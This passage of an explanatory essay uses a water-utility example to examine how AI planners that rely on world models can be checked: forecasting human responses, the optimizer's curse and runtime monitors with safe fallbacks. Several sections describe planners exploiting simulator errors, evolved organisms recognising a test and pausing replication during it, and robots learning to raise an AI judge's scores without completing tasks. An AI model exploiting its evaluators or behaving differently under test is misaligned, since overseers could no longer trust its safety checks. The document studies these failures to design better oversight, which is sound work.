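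(2 + 0.14 − 0.15) / (0.14 + 0.15) ≈ 7

times the predicted effect on investment when it switches on. For a credit that is typically off for five years and on for one, the ratio is about 4.5. Lucas expected a more realistic treatment of delays to lower these figures somewhat.

The solution is to model how people decide, instead of only what they did. Anyone who knew the households' costs in the example could have predicted the 20%. Lucas thought such forecasts were feasible when a government follows a stable rule that people understand, and concluded that policy makers who want to forecast citizens' responses "must take the latter into their confidence". He saw no reason to expect any model to accurately forecast the response to a one-off, unexplained action. Many of the novel actions in an AI's plan would be one-off and unexplained.

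The practical importance of the critique varies. NCCEH's *Understanding microbial indicators for drinking water assessment*, a guide from a Canadian public health centre, warns that repeating advisories affects how well they work and can reduce public confidence in the water system, which supports the direction of the example. But real households are unlikely to calculate as neatly as the ones in the table. In the survey by Rundblad and colleagues, only 47% of the Northamptonshire residents who had received advice remembered it as a single notice to boil water, and 41% thought more than one kind of advice was in force. People who are unsure what the notice says can hardly know what share of past notices was justified. They may take years to react to a new rule, or react to a rumour instead. This keeps the old records useful for longer but makes the eventual change harder to predict.

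### Forecasts that change what they predict

The company's forecast can affect the outcome too. Suppose 70% of households would boil their water if nobody published a forecast. The local paper then prints the company's estimate, and some residents take it as a sign that ignoring the notice is normal. If the published forecast is f, say the share who boil is

R(f) = 30% + f/2.

If the company publishes a forecast that 70% of households will boil their water, 65% do, so publishing the forecast makes it wrong. If the company corrects the forecast to 65%, 62.5% do. The only forecast that comes true is 60%, which leads 60% of households to boil their water.

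An accurate public forecast therefore has to satisfy f = R(f). At least one such forecast exists if R has no sudden jumps, because R can't be below 0% when f is 0% or above 100% when f is 100%, so R(f) must equal f somewhere in that range. There may be several such forecasts. For example, if the company announces that shops will run out of bottled water, people may rush to buy it and the shops will run out, but if it announces that there will be plenty, nobody hurries and there is plenty. Both forecasts would be accurate, so the overseer can't use accuracy to choose between them. The overseer has to treat the announcement as another action in the plan and judge it by its consequences.

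This creates a problem for publishing models so that outsiders can criticise them. Residents may behave differently after reading a forecast of how many of them will ignore a notice, whereas publishing a hydraulic model doesn't change how water flows. The company could keep the forecast private, but then outsiders couldn't criticise it. If the company publishes the forecast, it needs to know R, and it probably has no records of how people respond to forecasts about themselves.

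### Experts forecasting experiments

In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope asked 208 academic experts to forecast the results of 15 treatments in an experiment with online workers. The experts' average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the results, but 96% of the experts were less accurate than that average. A company that consults one behavioural scientist about its letter should therefore expect a noticeably worse forecast than it would get by averaging the forecasts of many.

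*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) examined a much wider range of studies, using 53,298 forecasts about 100 projects, 66 of which had results. The average forecast was again quite predictive, although forecasters tended to overestimate the effects. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the field didn't help, and more confident forecasters tended to be less accurate.

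Experts have also failed to pick the best of many plausible options, which may be the task an overseer would most want to give them. A 2021 "megastudy" led by Katherine Milkman tested 54 programmes for encouraging exercise on about 61,000 members of an American gym chain. Outside judges couldn't predict which programmes would work best. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the correlation of 0.77, because it is easier to rank treatments whose effects differ a lot than dozens of similar ones.

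### Language models as simulated participants

Language models can make such forecasts more cheaply. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments with 476 treatment effects (the differences an intervention makes, compared with not receiving it). The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual ones, at least as good as that of human forecasters.

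A high correlation doesn't show that the predicted effects are the right size, because predictions that were all three times too large would still have a correlation of 1. These experiments also measured answers to survey questions, whereas the water company needs to know what people will do in their kitchens. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested predictions of real-world behaviour and reported 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments, with lower accuracy on topics such as ethnicity and social norms. But the experiments came from well-known economics publications, so some of the results may have been in the models' training data.

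Training on human data makes simulated answers more realistic. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. On studies left out of training, its predictions were 26% closer to the distribution of human responses than the original model's.

Simulated answers can be realistic and still give the wrong treatment effect. Suppose 80% of households would boil their water after letter A and 85% after letter B. A simulation that predicts 83% for A and 81% for B is within 4 points on both, but it wrongly ranks A above B.

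Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found this problem in a climate experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. They had three small, older language models simulate each participant's beliefs, support for policies and actions, and compared the models with two simple regressions fitted to human data. The language models predicted individual responses nearly as well as the regressions, with average errors of 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 23 to 24. But their errors on treatment effects were about twice as large as the regressions', at 8.7 to 9.4 points compared with 4.3 to 4.4.

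Tuning the simulations for realism often made their estimates of treatment effects less accurate. Li and Ji gave each model examples of real answers from similar people. Of the prompts they compared, this one produced the most realistic individual responses, but it increased the error in the estimated treatment effect in 8 of 9 cases. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions about actions, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points.

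Actions were the hardest outcome to predict. Among the human participants, beliefs about climate change correlated with action at only 0.11. In one of the language models, the correlation was 0.39 with the basic prompt and 0.75 with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning from values to behaviour. Similarly, a simulated resident may boil the water because they agree it is dangerous, when a real resident who agrees would still fill a glass from the tap out of habit.

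*Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (2026) also describes simulated participants as unreliable, and is mainly about using model predictions to supplement human data, not replace it. The water company could do this by testing both letters on a few hundred households and using the simulation to make the comparison more precise.

### Results published after the models' training

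The newest models do considerably better when researchers ask them to predict the effect directly. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave language models the plans that economists had registered before running their studies. The models had no web access, and the studies' results became public only after the models' training data ended. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers.

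The most recent model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions from 21 papers released since May 2026. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations and its mean error was 0.098. Vivalt's baseline, which predicted each paper's effects from the average of the other papers, had a median error of 0.082 and a mean error of 0.122. The mean squared error, which penalises large misses more heavily, was 0.021 for Astra, 0.035 for that baseline and 0.040 for always predicting no effect. Part of the error comes from chance variation in the studies. Where Vivalt could subtract this, Astra's mean squared error was less than half the baseline's.

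These errors are small enough for the predictions to be useful. If 80% of households boil their water, one standard deviation is √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4, or 40 percentage points. A median error of 0.053 standard deviations would then be about 2 points, and a mean error of 0.098 about 4 points.

The models' uncertainty estimates were also reasonably well calibrated. The models gave ranges that were supposed to contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained it 75% to 83% of the time, and for the oldest, GPT-5.1, 65% of the time. Wider ranges generally went with larger errors, so an overseer can use the width to see which forecasts to trust less.

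Leaked results probably don't explain the models' success. When Vivalt removed the papers each model had predicted best, up to about half of the sample, the models still beat the baseline on the rest. But the sample favours studies with detailed plans, which may be easier to forecast. It's hard to tell why these models did so much better than Li and Ji's, because Vivalt's models are newer and also had a different task, forecasting an average effect instead of simulating thousands of individual participants.

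As with the robot simulator, a forecast that is good enough for choosing between two options is much weaker support for answering the company's query, which is whether the chance that fewer than 90% of households boil their drinking water is below 1 in 20. The answer depends on the level of compliance, which differed by 24 points between the two British incidents. Even an accurate forecast that letter B will beat letter A by 5 points doesn't show whether compliance with B will be 75% or 95%. The query also concerns the worst 5% of cases, while Vivalt tested the middle 80%.

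Forecasting experiments accurately does not resolve the Lucas critique either. A trial usually measures how people respond while the surrounding rules stay the same, so a model that predicts trials perfectly may still be wrong about what happens after the company has used the winning letter 60 times.

### Allowing for every response

Nondeterminism, which Dalrymple and colleagues suggest for modelling people, avoids forecasting them altogether. If B is the set of all combinations of household behaviour that the model allows, the plan passes when

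harm(b) ≤ limit, for every b in B.

This handles the Lucas critique if the set is wide enough, because the proof then holds even when households change how they respond to notices.

Choosing the set is the hard part. Suppose the works contaminates the water of 10,000 households, and someone falls ill in 1 in 20 of the households that drink it unboiled. The company will accept illness in at most 60 households, on average.

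| Share of households that the model allows to boil | Worst case | Households with illness | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 100% | Nobody boils | 500 | Reject |
| 70% to 95%, roughly the range in the two British incidents | 70% boil | 150 | Reject |
| 90% to 100% | 90% boil | 50 | Approve |

The first set is certainly wide enough, but the company can never approve this plan with it. The third set allows approval only because someone has assumed that at least 90% of households will boil their water. That assumption is the forecast the method was supposed to replace, and a reader could easily mistake it for a technical detail of the proof.

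Adding probabilities to the model can make the problem even harder to see. Suppose the model gives each household a 90% to 100% chance of boiling its water, independently of the others. Even at 90%, the number that boil would almost always be within 100 of 9,000, and the chance of it falling below 8,800 would be less than one in a billion. That figure is far too low, because all the households depend on the same text message and listen to the same radio station. If the message fails to go out, thousands of them will drink unboiled water.

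Even the widest range covers only the behaviours somebody listed. The set in the table allows people to boil their water or not. During the "Do Not Drink" stage of the flood incident, 42.1% of respondents to the earlier survey used boiled tap water for hot drinks, which the notice had also told them to avoid. A model in which people either obeyed the notice or drank unboiled tap water would have left them out.

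The calculation still shows the company how much depends on the residents. Illness stays within the limit if at least 88% of households boil their water. The figures from past incidents were 70.7% and 95.0%, so the company shouldn't rely on the notice alone. It could instead flush and disinfect the main before reconnecting it. If that cuts the rate of illness from 1 in 20 to 1 in 200, then 50 households are affected even if nobody boils their water, and the plan passes with the widest set. The engineers then have to be right about the disinfection, which they can test by sampling the water before anyone drinks it.

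## Planners that exploit a model's errors

A planner that chooses plans by their scores in a model is more likely to choose a plan if the model underestimates its risk, because that plan scores better than it should. The planner can therefore make the model misleading without changing anything in the real world, unlike residents, who can make a forecast wrong by reacting to a plan.

Suppose the planner uses the river model without insects to compare 1,000 treatment chemicals. Of these, 950 poison fish directly, 40 starve them by killing the insects, and 10 are harmless. The model is right about 96% of the chemicals, because it misjudges only the 40. But it judges 50 chemicals safe, and 40 of those are harmful, so it is wrong about 80% of the chemicals the planner might propose.

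An ordinary search finds such errors even if the planner doesn't know about the insects or intend to deceive anyone. A deceptive planner could also look for them on purpose.

### The optimizer's curse

Random errors are enough to cause the problem, even if the model has no blind spot. Suppose each of 1,000 valve sequences would really cause a peak of 11 bar, and the simulator's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 bar. The planner picks the sequence with the lowest predicted peak, which will be about 9.4 bar. That prediction is about 1.6 bar, or 3.2 standard deviations, too low, so the plan looks safer than it is. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

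For n equally risky plans whose errors have standard deviation σ, the expected gap between appearance and reality is

gap = σ × ∫ x · n · F(x)^(n−1) · f(x) dx,

where f and F are the density and the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. The integral is the average value of the largest of n random draws.

| Plans compared | Expected gap, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
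| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 |

If the company's limit is 10 bar, about 23 of the 1,000 sequences will pass, although none should. Validating the simulator on randomly chosen closures wouldn't reveal this, because its errors average zero.

The overestimate doesn't depend on the errors being normally distributed or independent. Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. If plan A has the highest safety score and plan B is truly the safest, then A scores at least as high as B but is at most as safe. So the model overestimates A's safety by at least as much as it overestimates B's. If the scores are unbiased, the average overestimate for B is zero, so the average overestimate for A is zero or more.

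### Shared errors and real differences

Errors that affect every plan equally don't change which plan scores best. If the simulator assumes the wrong static pressure, for example, all 1,000 predictions move together. When every pair of errors has correlation r, the gap shrinks by a factor of √(1 − r), so a correlation of 0.9 reduces it from 3.24 standard deviations to about 1.0. But the shared error could still put all 1,000 plans over the limit.

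The gap is also smaller when the plans differ in true value, because the plan with the highest estimate is then more likely to be the best one. For three options with evenly spaced true values, the gap is 0.85 standard deviations if the options are equally good, 0.54 if they are one standard deviation apart, 0.21 at two and 0.07 at three. These figures come from *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007), which replaced figures in the original paper that were too low.

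With many plans, the gap can stay large. Suppose the true peaks of the 1,000 sequences also vary, with a standard deviation of 0.5 bar around 11. The winner now looks about 2.3 bar better than average but is really about 1.15 bar better. The search was worth doing, but half of the apparent improvement is error. Smith and Winkler correct for this by moving each score towards the value expected beforehand, in this case halfway. This removes the average disappointment if the assumed spreads are right. Ben-Haim asks where those probabilities would come from, which is a serious problem when the plans are novel.

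The search can do serious damage when the model is less accurate for some plans than for others. Suppose 900 familiar sequences would each peak at 11 bar, and the simulator's predictions for them are typically off by 0.2 bar. Another 100 unusual sequences would each peak at 12 bar, and the predictions for them are typically off by 2 bar. The lowest predicted peak is about 10.4 bar among the familiar sequences and about 7.0 bar among the unusual ones. The planner therefore chooses an unusual sequence, although its actual peak would be higher and the simulator is less accurate for it.

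### Evolved creatures and faulty physics

Some of the clearest examples of exploiting a model's errors come from evolutionary algorithms, which keep the best-scoring candidates, vary them at random and repeat. These algorithms have no concept of a simulator or of cheating. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories about them.

In the 1990s, Karl Sims bred virtual creatures to swim in a physics simulator. The simulator calculated motion in small steps, and its errors built up when something moved fast. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts quickly, which gave them free energy and impossible speeds. In a later project with soft robots, the simulator took longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells and sank into the ground between steps. The simulator corrected this by pushing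 them upward, which moved them along.

In a 1997 project, Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. The search almost immediately produced solutions with nearly perfect scores. They applied a force so large that the program could not store the number correctly and sometimes recorded it as zero, which it scored as no stress on the aircraft or pilot. This is the most worrying example for the water company because one of the most dangerous possible actions got a perfect safety score.

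Fixing the fault that a search has found doesn't always help. William Punch worked with physicists who had a well-vetted model of the forces between carbon atoms and wanted to find low-energy arrangements of them. The search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists changed the model to forbid this, and the next results violated another physical law.

Even behaviour that looks like deception can arise this way. Charles Ofria tried to stop digital organisms from evolving faster replication by testing each mutant in a separate environment and removing any that replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test's inputs and stop replicating during the test.

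Lehman and colleagues chose these stories from 90 submissions, so the stories aren't evidence of how often this happens. The errors in them are also unusually easy to notice. Anyone can see that a creature swimming at an impossible speed is wrong, but a valve sequence whose predicted peak pressure is 1.6 bar too low looks ordinary.

### Searching inside a learned world model

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an AI system learns by trial and error to increase a score, call this problem model exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines it as a reversal, where one policy is better than another according to the model but worse in reality. It proves that if an agent can vary its policy continuously, such a reversal exists for every model, unless the model ranks all policies equally or in exactly their real order. The reversal may be tiny, however, which makes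 the result less alarming.

The same paper limits how large a reversal can be. Let δ be the model's largest error in the probabilities of what happens next, and let the agent earn between 0 and 1 point per step. If the agent effectively plans H steps ahead, no reversal can exceed about

H² × δ.

With an error of 0.001, that is 0.1 points out of a possible 10 over 10 steps, but 10 points out of a possible 100 over 100 steps. A plan with 400 valve movements is therefore much more vulnerable to the model's errors than a plan that closes one valve.

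Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured the effect in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* Their main planner proposes 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, generates new ones similar to those, and repeats this 30 times. After every round, they carried out the planner's current plan in the true simulator. On a task of getting through a door in a wall, success rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost kept falling throughout the 30 rounds.

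The cause was an error in the training data. The images showed the agent moving two units for each unit of action, while the recorded positions showed it moving one. The model had learned both, and its accuracy looked normal, but the search found plans that exploited the conflict. Tian and colleagues couldn't reliably distinguish the failing plans from good ones by looking at the model's predictions, because the search had selected both for predictions that looked like success.

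Not every planner has this problem. Of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner tested, seven ended up failing 14% to 68% of the problems they had solved in an earlier round, but the other six failed 8% or less. In *Dream-MPC* (2026), predicted and actual scores stayed close on a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum. The paper suggests this is because the planner looked only a short way ahead and replanned at every step.

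Training inside a flawed model can also be worthwhile. In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies inside a video world model that sometimes shows a successful grasp when the real robot would miss. They started many imagined runs near the critical moments, so errors had less time to build up, and later retrained the model on data from the improved policy. On one real robot arm, success rose from 51% to 80%, compared with 64% for an earlier method that treats its video model as an ordinary simulator. On a less precise arm, success rose from 16% to 29%, compared with 19% for the earlier method. The two methods used different video models, so the precautions may not explain the whole difference.

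### Remedies and what they cost

Tian and colleagues tried several remedies on the wall task:

| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| Full search, no remedy | 39% |
| Actions kept within the range of the training data | 52% |
| Search stopped at its best round | 56% |
| Penalty where five models disagree | 61% |
| Check that the predicted movements match the planned actions | 76% |
| Model retrained on corrected data | 82% |

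Correcting the data worked best, but someone first has to find the error. The check in the row above it uses a small extra network to estimate what action would lead from one predicted state to the next. If the estimate differs from the planned action, the planner penalizes the plan. This takes very little computing time, but it did not significantly help the six planners that rarely lost solved problems, and one of them fell from 67% to 52%.

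**Penalties for uncertainty.** The planner can add a multiple of the model's estimated error to each predicted risk. In the example with familiar and unusual sequences, adding three standard deviations changes the best scores to about 11.0 bar for the familiar sequences and 13.0 bar for the unusual ones, so the planner correctly chooses a familiar one. But if the model underestimates its error on the unusual sequences, putting it at 0.2 bar as well, their best score is 7.6 bar and the planner still chooses an unusual one. Stricter versions plan for the worst case in a set of possible models, or treat any step the model is very uncertain about as a dead end.

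Pessimism also makes the planner reject good plans. *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested how a robot world model scored actions that had failed in reality. In one set of tasks, the model gave 79% of the failures a score that suggested success. In another, it did so for only 2.5% of the failures, but it also scored more than 99% of the real successes as failures. An evaluator who counted only the missed failures would therefore have preferred a model that rejects nearly every action.

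**Ensembles.** Averaging five models with independent errors divides the standard deviation of the error by √5, so the gap for 1,000 equal plans falls from 3.24 of the original standard deviations to 1.45. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the gap falls only to 2.5, and adding more such models can't bring it below about 2.3. The five models on the wall task presumably learned from the same faulty data, which may be why they helped only moderately.

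Searching 10 plans instead of 1,000 roughly halves both the gap and the real benefit. In the example where the sequences truly differ, the winner would be about 0.5 bar better than average instead of 1.15.

Even when each action is limited to its tested range, a planner can still combine ordinary actions in untested ways. On a task with a robot arm and a cube, only 3% of the planned actions were out of range before the limit was applied, and the limit didn't reduce the share of solved problems that the planner later failed. Using only whole sequences that people have already tried is safer, but those sequences may not suit the current goal.

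*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) proposes running the planner's action sequences in the true environment and retraining the model on the results. This targets the errors that the planner exploits. It also requires someone to carry out plans that the model may have misjudged, which is acceptable when failures are minor, such as a robot dropping an object, but not when they are serious, such as a burst water main.

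### A judge that took no part in the search

A model that the search has exploited may still be useful for evaluating other plans. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CriticJEPA*, using one unchanged world model and a simulated robot in a maze. At each of 300 points, they took eight plans from each of three sources, carried them out, and compared the results with the model's predictions. Optimism here means how much further from the goal a plan ended than the model predicted.

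| Source of the plans | Correlation between predicted and real ranking | Average optimism | Real error of the plan the model picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long search against the model | −0.03 | 17.4 | 24.3 |
| Recorded actions from similar situations | 0.41 | 1.9 | 30.1 |
| A separate network that proposes plans for the goal | 0.28 | 1.2 | 23.0 |

The model ranked plans found by searching against it no better than chance. This may be partly because a long search leaves only plans with similar scores, which are harder to rank, but that wouldn't explain why the model was also much more optimistic about these plans. The model ranked the recorded actions most accurately, but choosing from them gave the worst results because nobody had selected them for the goal. It also ranked the separate network's plans well, and choosing from those gave good results, so the overseer may gain more from changing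 how the planner generates plans than from improving the model.

The other option is to keep a second model away from the planner and use it only to judge the final plan. If the two models' errors are independent, the second model's error on the chosen plan averages zero, however long the planner searched. If the errors have correlation r and are about the same size, the second model overestimates the plan's safety by r times as much as the first. With 1,000 equally safe plans and a correlation of 0.5, it overestimates by about 1.6 standard deviations of its error.

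Two models can have correlated errors even if different teams built them. Both may be trained on the same valve logs, use the same 1962 drawing of the pipe wall, or leave out vapour pockets. The same 40 chemicals would pass a second river model that also left out insects. In their survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Xiaoma Wang and colleagues describe shared data and representations as a source of common-mode failure, in which one fault defeats several safeguards at once.

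A judge also loses its independence if the planner can keep submitting plans until one is approved. Suppose the limit is 10 bar, every plan would actually peak at 11 bar, and the second model's errors are independent from plan to plan, with a standard deviation of 0.5 bar. The model has about a 2.3% chance of wrongly approving each plan. If the planner submits another plan after each rejection, the chance that at least one of 100 is approved is 90%. The company therefore has to count submissions and treat repeated rejections as evidence against the whole set of plans.

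A planner trained on a judge's verdicts learns to produce what the judge approves of. *SOLE-R1* (2026) reports that when general-purpose AI models such as GPT-5 and Gemini watched robots and scored their progress during training, the robots mainly learned behaviour that raised the scores without completing the task. For example, the judges missed brief events and gave partial credit when an object was only close to its target.

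### People face the same selection

The same calculation applies if an engineer checks the plans instead of a second model. If the engineer approves 1 bad plan in 100 and the errors are independent, a planner that submits 100 bad plans has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. Engineers also tend to share training, textbooks and habits, so a bad plan that gets past one engineer is more likely than other bad plans to get past the next.

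*What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?* (Vilkkumaa and Liesiö, 2022) found evidence that selection affects real decisions by organisations. It studied 5,610 decisions about transport infrastructure projects, each with between 1 and 33 options. In total, the chosen options cost $2.77 billion more than estimated. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö attribute only about 24% of this to a general tendency to underestimate costs, and the rest to choosing the options that looked best. The split depends on their statistical model, because nobody learns what the rejected options would have cost. The study concerns project costs rather than judgments of AI-written plans, but the mechanism is the same.

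An engineer reviewing a single plan can't see this effect, because the 999 rejected plans aren't shown. It helps to know how many plans the planner compared and which model it used to compare them. With an error of 0.5 bar and equally risky plans, the engineer should allow for a gap of about 0.8 bar if the planner compared 10 plans and 2.4 bar if it compared a million. If the planner learned to plan by training inside the model, much of the search happened before anyone asked for a plan, and there may be no meaningful count of compared plans to report.

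## Small trials and monitoring while the plan runs

Even if the engineers can't find out how hard the planner searched, they can carry out a small part of its plan and compare the result with the model's prediction. If the two agree, they take a larger step and compare again. This replaces one untestable forecast about the full closure with a series of smaller ones, and the company tests each before relying on the next.

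### Closing the valve in stages

The plan calls for stopping water that moves at 0.5 metres per second. Suppose the crew first slows the flow to 0.1 metres per second and then shuts the valve quickly. The wave speed is somewhere between 1,000 and 1,300 metres per second, so the surge formula gives a range from

1,000 × 1,000 × 0.1 = 100,000 pascals, or 1.0 bar, to

1,000 × 1,300 × 0.1 = 130,000 pascals, or 1.3 bar.

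If the gauge shows a rise of 2 bar, the model is wrong somewhere. An error in the wave speed alone can't explain that reading, because the wave would have to travel at 2,000 metres per second, faster than sound in open water. The crew should look for a faulty flow meter, or a second valve that closed at the same moment. They have found out that the model is wrong at a pressure of 7 bar, in a pipe rated at 16 bar.

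A reading inside the range also narrows the prediction. A rise of 1.1 bar implies a wave speed of about 1,100 m/s, which changes the predicted surge for the full closure from 5.0–6.5 bar to about 5.5 bar.

It doesn't rule out a vapour pocket, though. At that wave speed, a pocket forms at the valve only if the water was moving faster than about 0.55 metres per second. On a hilltop where the static pressure is 2 bar, the threshold is about 0.27. Trials there at 0.1 and 0.2 would match the formula without showing that a pocket can form at 0.3.

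The size of the steps therefore matters. A crew that goes straight from 0.2 to 0.5 first meets the pocket during the full closure. A crew that tries 0.3 first meets it when the predicted peak is only 8.3 bar, and even a surge twice as large as predicted would bring the peak to 11.6 bar. Somebody has to decide whether allowing for a factor of two is enough, and the earlier trials can't settle this.

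A few trials also can't rule out a rare burst. After 20 closures without one, the 95% upper bound on the probability of a burst is still about 14% per closure.

### From a proof to a check on site

A crew can compare a few readings by eye, but an automatic controller may make thousands of decisions a day. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, developed a way to derive an automatic check from a proof. Their running example happens to be a water tank. A controller sets the net flow f into the tank at least once every ε seconds. If x is the amount of water in the tank and m is the maximum, the model lets the controller choose any flow, in litres per second, that satisfies

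−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε.

The tank then can't overflow before the next decision, and a theorem prover can show that the level always stays between 0 and m. But the proof covers only the model. The real controller may be a neural network that nobody has verified, and the real tank may leak.

The obvious check is whether the level is still below m, but by the time that check fails the tank has overflowed. ModelPlex checks something else, which is whether the model could have produced the latest reading. The derivation has three steps:

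1. State the claim that at least one run of the model leads from the previous reading to the present one. This is the right condition, but a computer can't evaluate it quickly, because the model contains a loop, free choices and a differential equation.
2. Have a theorem prover try to prove the claim before the system runs. The prover reduces the loop to a single pass, replaces the free choice of flow with the observed flow, and replaces the differential equation with its solution.
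3. Collect whatever the prover can't prove. Only arithmetic is left, which is true for some readings and false for others, and this arithmetic becomes the monitor.

For the tank, with x⁺ for the new level, f⁺ for the flow and t⁺ for the time since the last decision, the monitor is

−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε,

x⁺ = x + f⁺ × t⁺,

0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε,

and neither level may be negative. Because these conditions imply the original claim, the monitor may raise unnecessary alarms but can't pass a reading that the model forbids. The prover needed less than a second to derive the part that checks the tank controller's commands, and about 23 seconds for a ground robot.

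Suppose the tank holds 1,000 litres and contains 970, and the controller decides once a minute. It may add at most 30/60 = 0.5 litres per second, so the monitor rejects a command to add 0.8. If the controller chooses 0.4, the tank should contain 994 litres a minute later. A reading of 998 is still safe, but the model can't explain it, so either the sensor is wrong or water is coming in from somewhere else. (A practical version allows some tolerance for sensor error.)

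Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the system starts in a state the proof covers, and every pair of successive readings passes, the system is safe at the latest reading. Any guarantee about the future also requires a limit on how far reality can depart from the model, and people have to choose that limit. If up to 0.05 litres per second of unexplained water might enter the tank, that adds up to 3 litres in a minute, and the largest permitted flow falls from 0.5 to 0.45 litres per second.

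Their simulation shows why checking commands isn't enough. At 4 seconds the controller gave an unsafe command, and the command monitor replaced it with an order to drain the tank. At 12 seconds unexpected water began to flow in. Every command was still permissible, so the command monitor raised no alarm, but the monitor on the whole model raised one at 14 seconds. Draining the tank then kept it safe because the disturbance was small.

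*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) extended the chain of proofs down to the program that runs on the machine, and tried it on ordinary robot hardware. The proofs still depend on a faithful model of the physical surroundings, which the monitors check while the robot runs. This answers much of the complaint that a model only moves the hard judgment elsewhere, at least for quantities the model contains. The guarantee in *ModelPlex* still holds when irrelevant quantities change, such as the water's temperature in the paper's example. Temperature may well be irrelevant to a tank, but it could determine whether a chemical kills trout, so a person has to know which quantities are relevant in each case.

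### Something safe to switch to

An alarm is useful only if the system can take a better action in response. Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* explains the Simplex architecture, which uses two controllers: a complex one that performs well but that nobody can verify, and a simple one that has been verified. The system carries out the complex controller's commands unless a command might take it outside the region where the simple controller can keep it stable.

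Sha's example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight software was new and complex, while its secondary controller used control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for over 25 years. The aircraft was meant to stay within the range of conditions that the older control laws could handle. Sha also counts people, such as a patient who presses a button for more morphine after surgery, among the components that nobody can verify. An overseer can treat an AI planner as another such component, without understanding how it chooses its actions.

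The hard part is finding the states from which the backup controller can still recover. *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates* does this with a type of proof that the system stays safe once the backup controller takes over. For the water main, the backup might reopen the valve. In a pipe one kilometre long, the pressure wave returns to the valve in about two seconds. A motor that needs thirty seconds to reopen the valve is too slow to help once a surge has started, so the system has to reject the command before the valve moves.

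According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), ModelPlex monitors can trigger a backup like Simplex monitors, but they come with a proof of correctness and check the physics as well as the commands. But if an alarm shows that the physics differs from the model, a backup verified with the same model may not work either. For example, a backup that relies on a pump is useless if the alarm went off because the pump failed.

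Dalrymple and colleagues give a partial answer with the example of a self-driving car. The backup gets a more limited safety specification and a world model with weaker assumptions. For instance, it doesn't have to drive well in traffic if it can stop the car at the roadside without hitting anyone. Because the backup assumes less about the world, it is more likely to work when something unexpected happens, though it still depends on some assumptions being true.

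### Monitors and time limits in guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want a monitor to look for signs that the world model is inaccurate and to disable the AI system if it finds any. They add that switching a system off can be dangerous, as with a moving car, so the backup has to bring the system to a safe state.

They also suggest approving an AI system for a limited time, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless someone has verified it again. The proof then has to cover only that period, which makes it easier to find. The water company could approve one night's valve movements instead of three months of work, and base the next night's proof on new measurements. But the period has to end at a point where stopping is acceptable, and the proof doesn't cover harm that appears later, such as fish dying after the period ends.

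ARIA's 2026 thesis gives monitoring two roles. In the first, software checks whether incoming observations are consistent with the mathematical model and shows people any anomalies that may affect safety. Ammann calls this defence in depth, meaning an extra layer of protection. In the second, the main controller, the monitor and the backup controller form one automated system, and the certificate covers their combined behaviour. Certifying them together is sensible because each could work correctly on its own while the switch between controllers takes too long.

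Delgrange would go further and keep verifying the system while it learns. If conditions change and the safety margin shrinks, the verifier could block risky changes to the system's policy or make the system collect more data.

### Detecting that a learned model no longer fits

For a learned world model, the monitor compares the model's predictions with what happens next. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) reports that a fully trained model's prediction errors stay largely flat over time, so a simple threshold on those errors was enough to flag unfamiliar situations.

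In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) trained a world model only on normal runs, including runs of two-armed robots handling cables in a data centre. They used the model's uncertainty as a warning score and set the alarm threshold from other normal runs, so that no more than a chosen share of normal runs would raise an alarm. The method detected 3.8% more failures than the next-best learned method, with about a twentieth as many trainable parameters.

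This limits false alarms but gives no guarantee about missed failures. Even the limit on false alarms depends on future normal runs resembling the earlier ones. Ward and colleagues warn that this may not hold when hardware wears or sensors drift, and both would be common at a water company.

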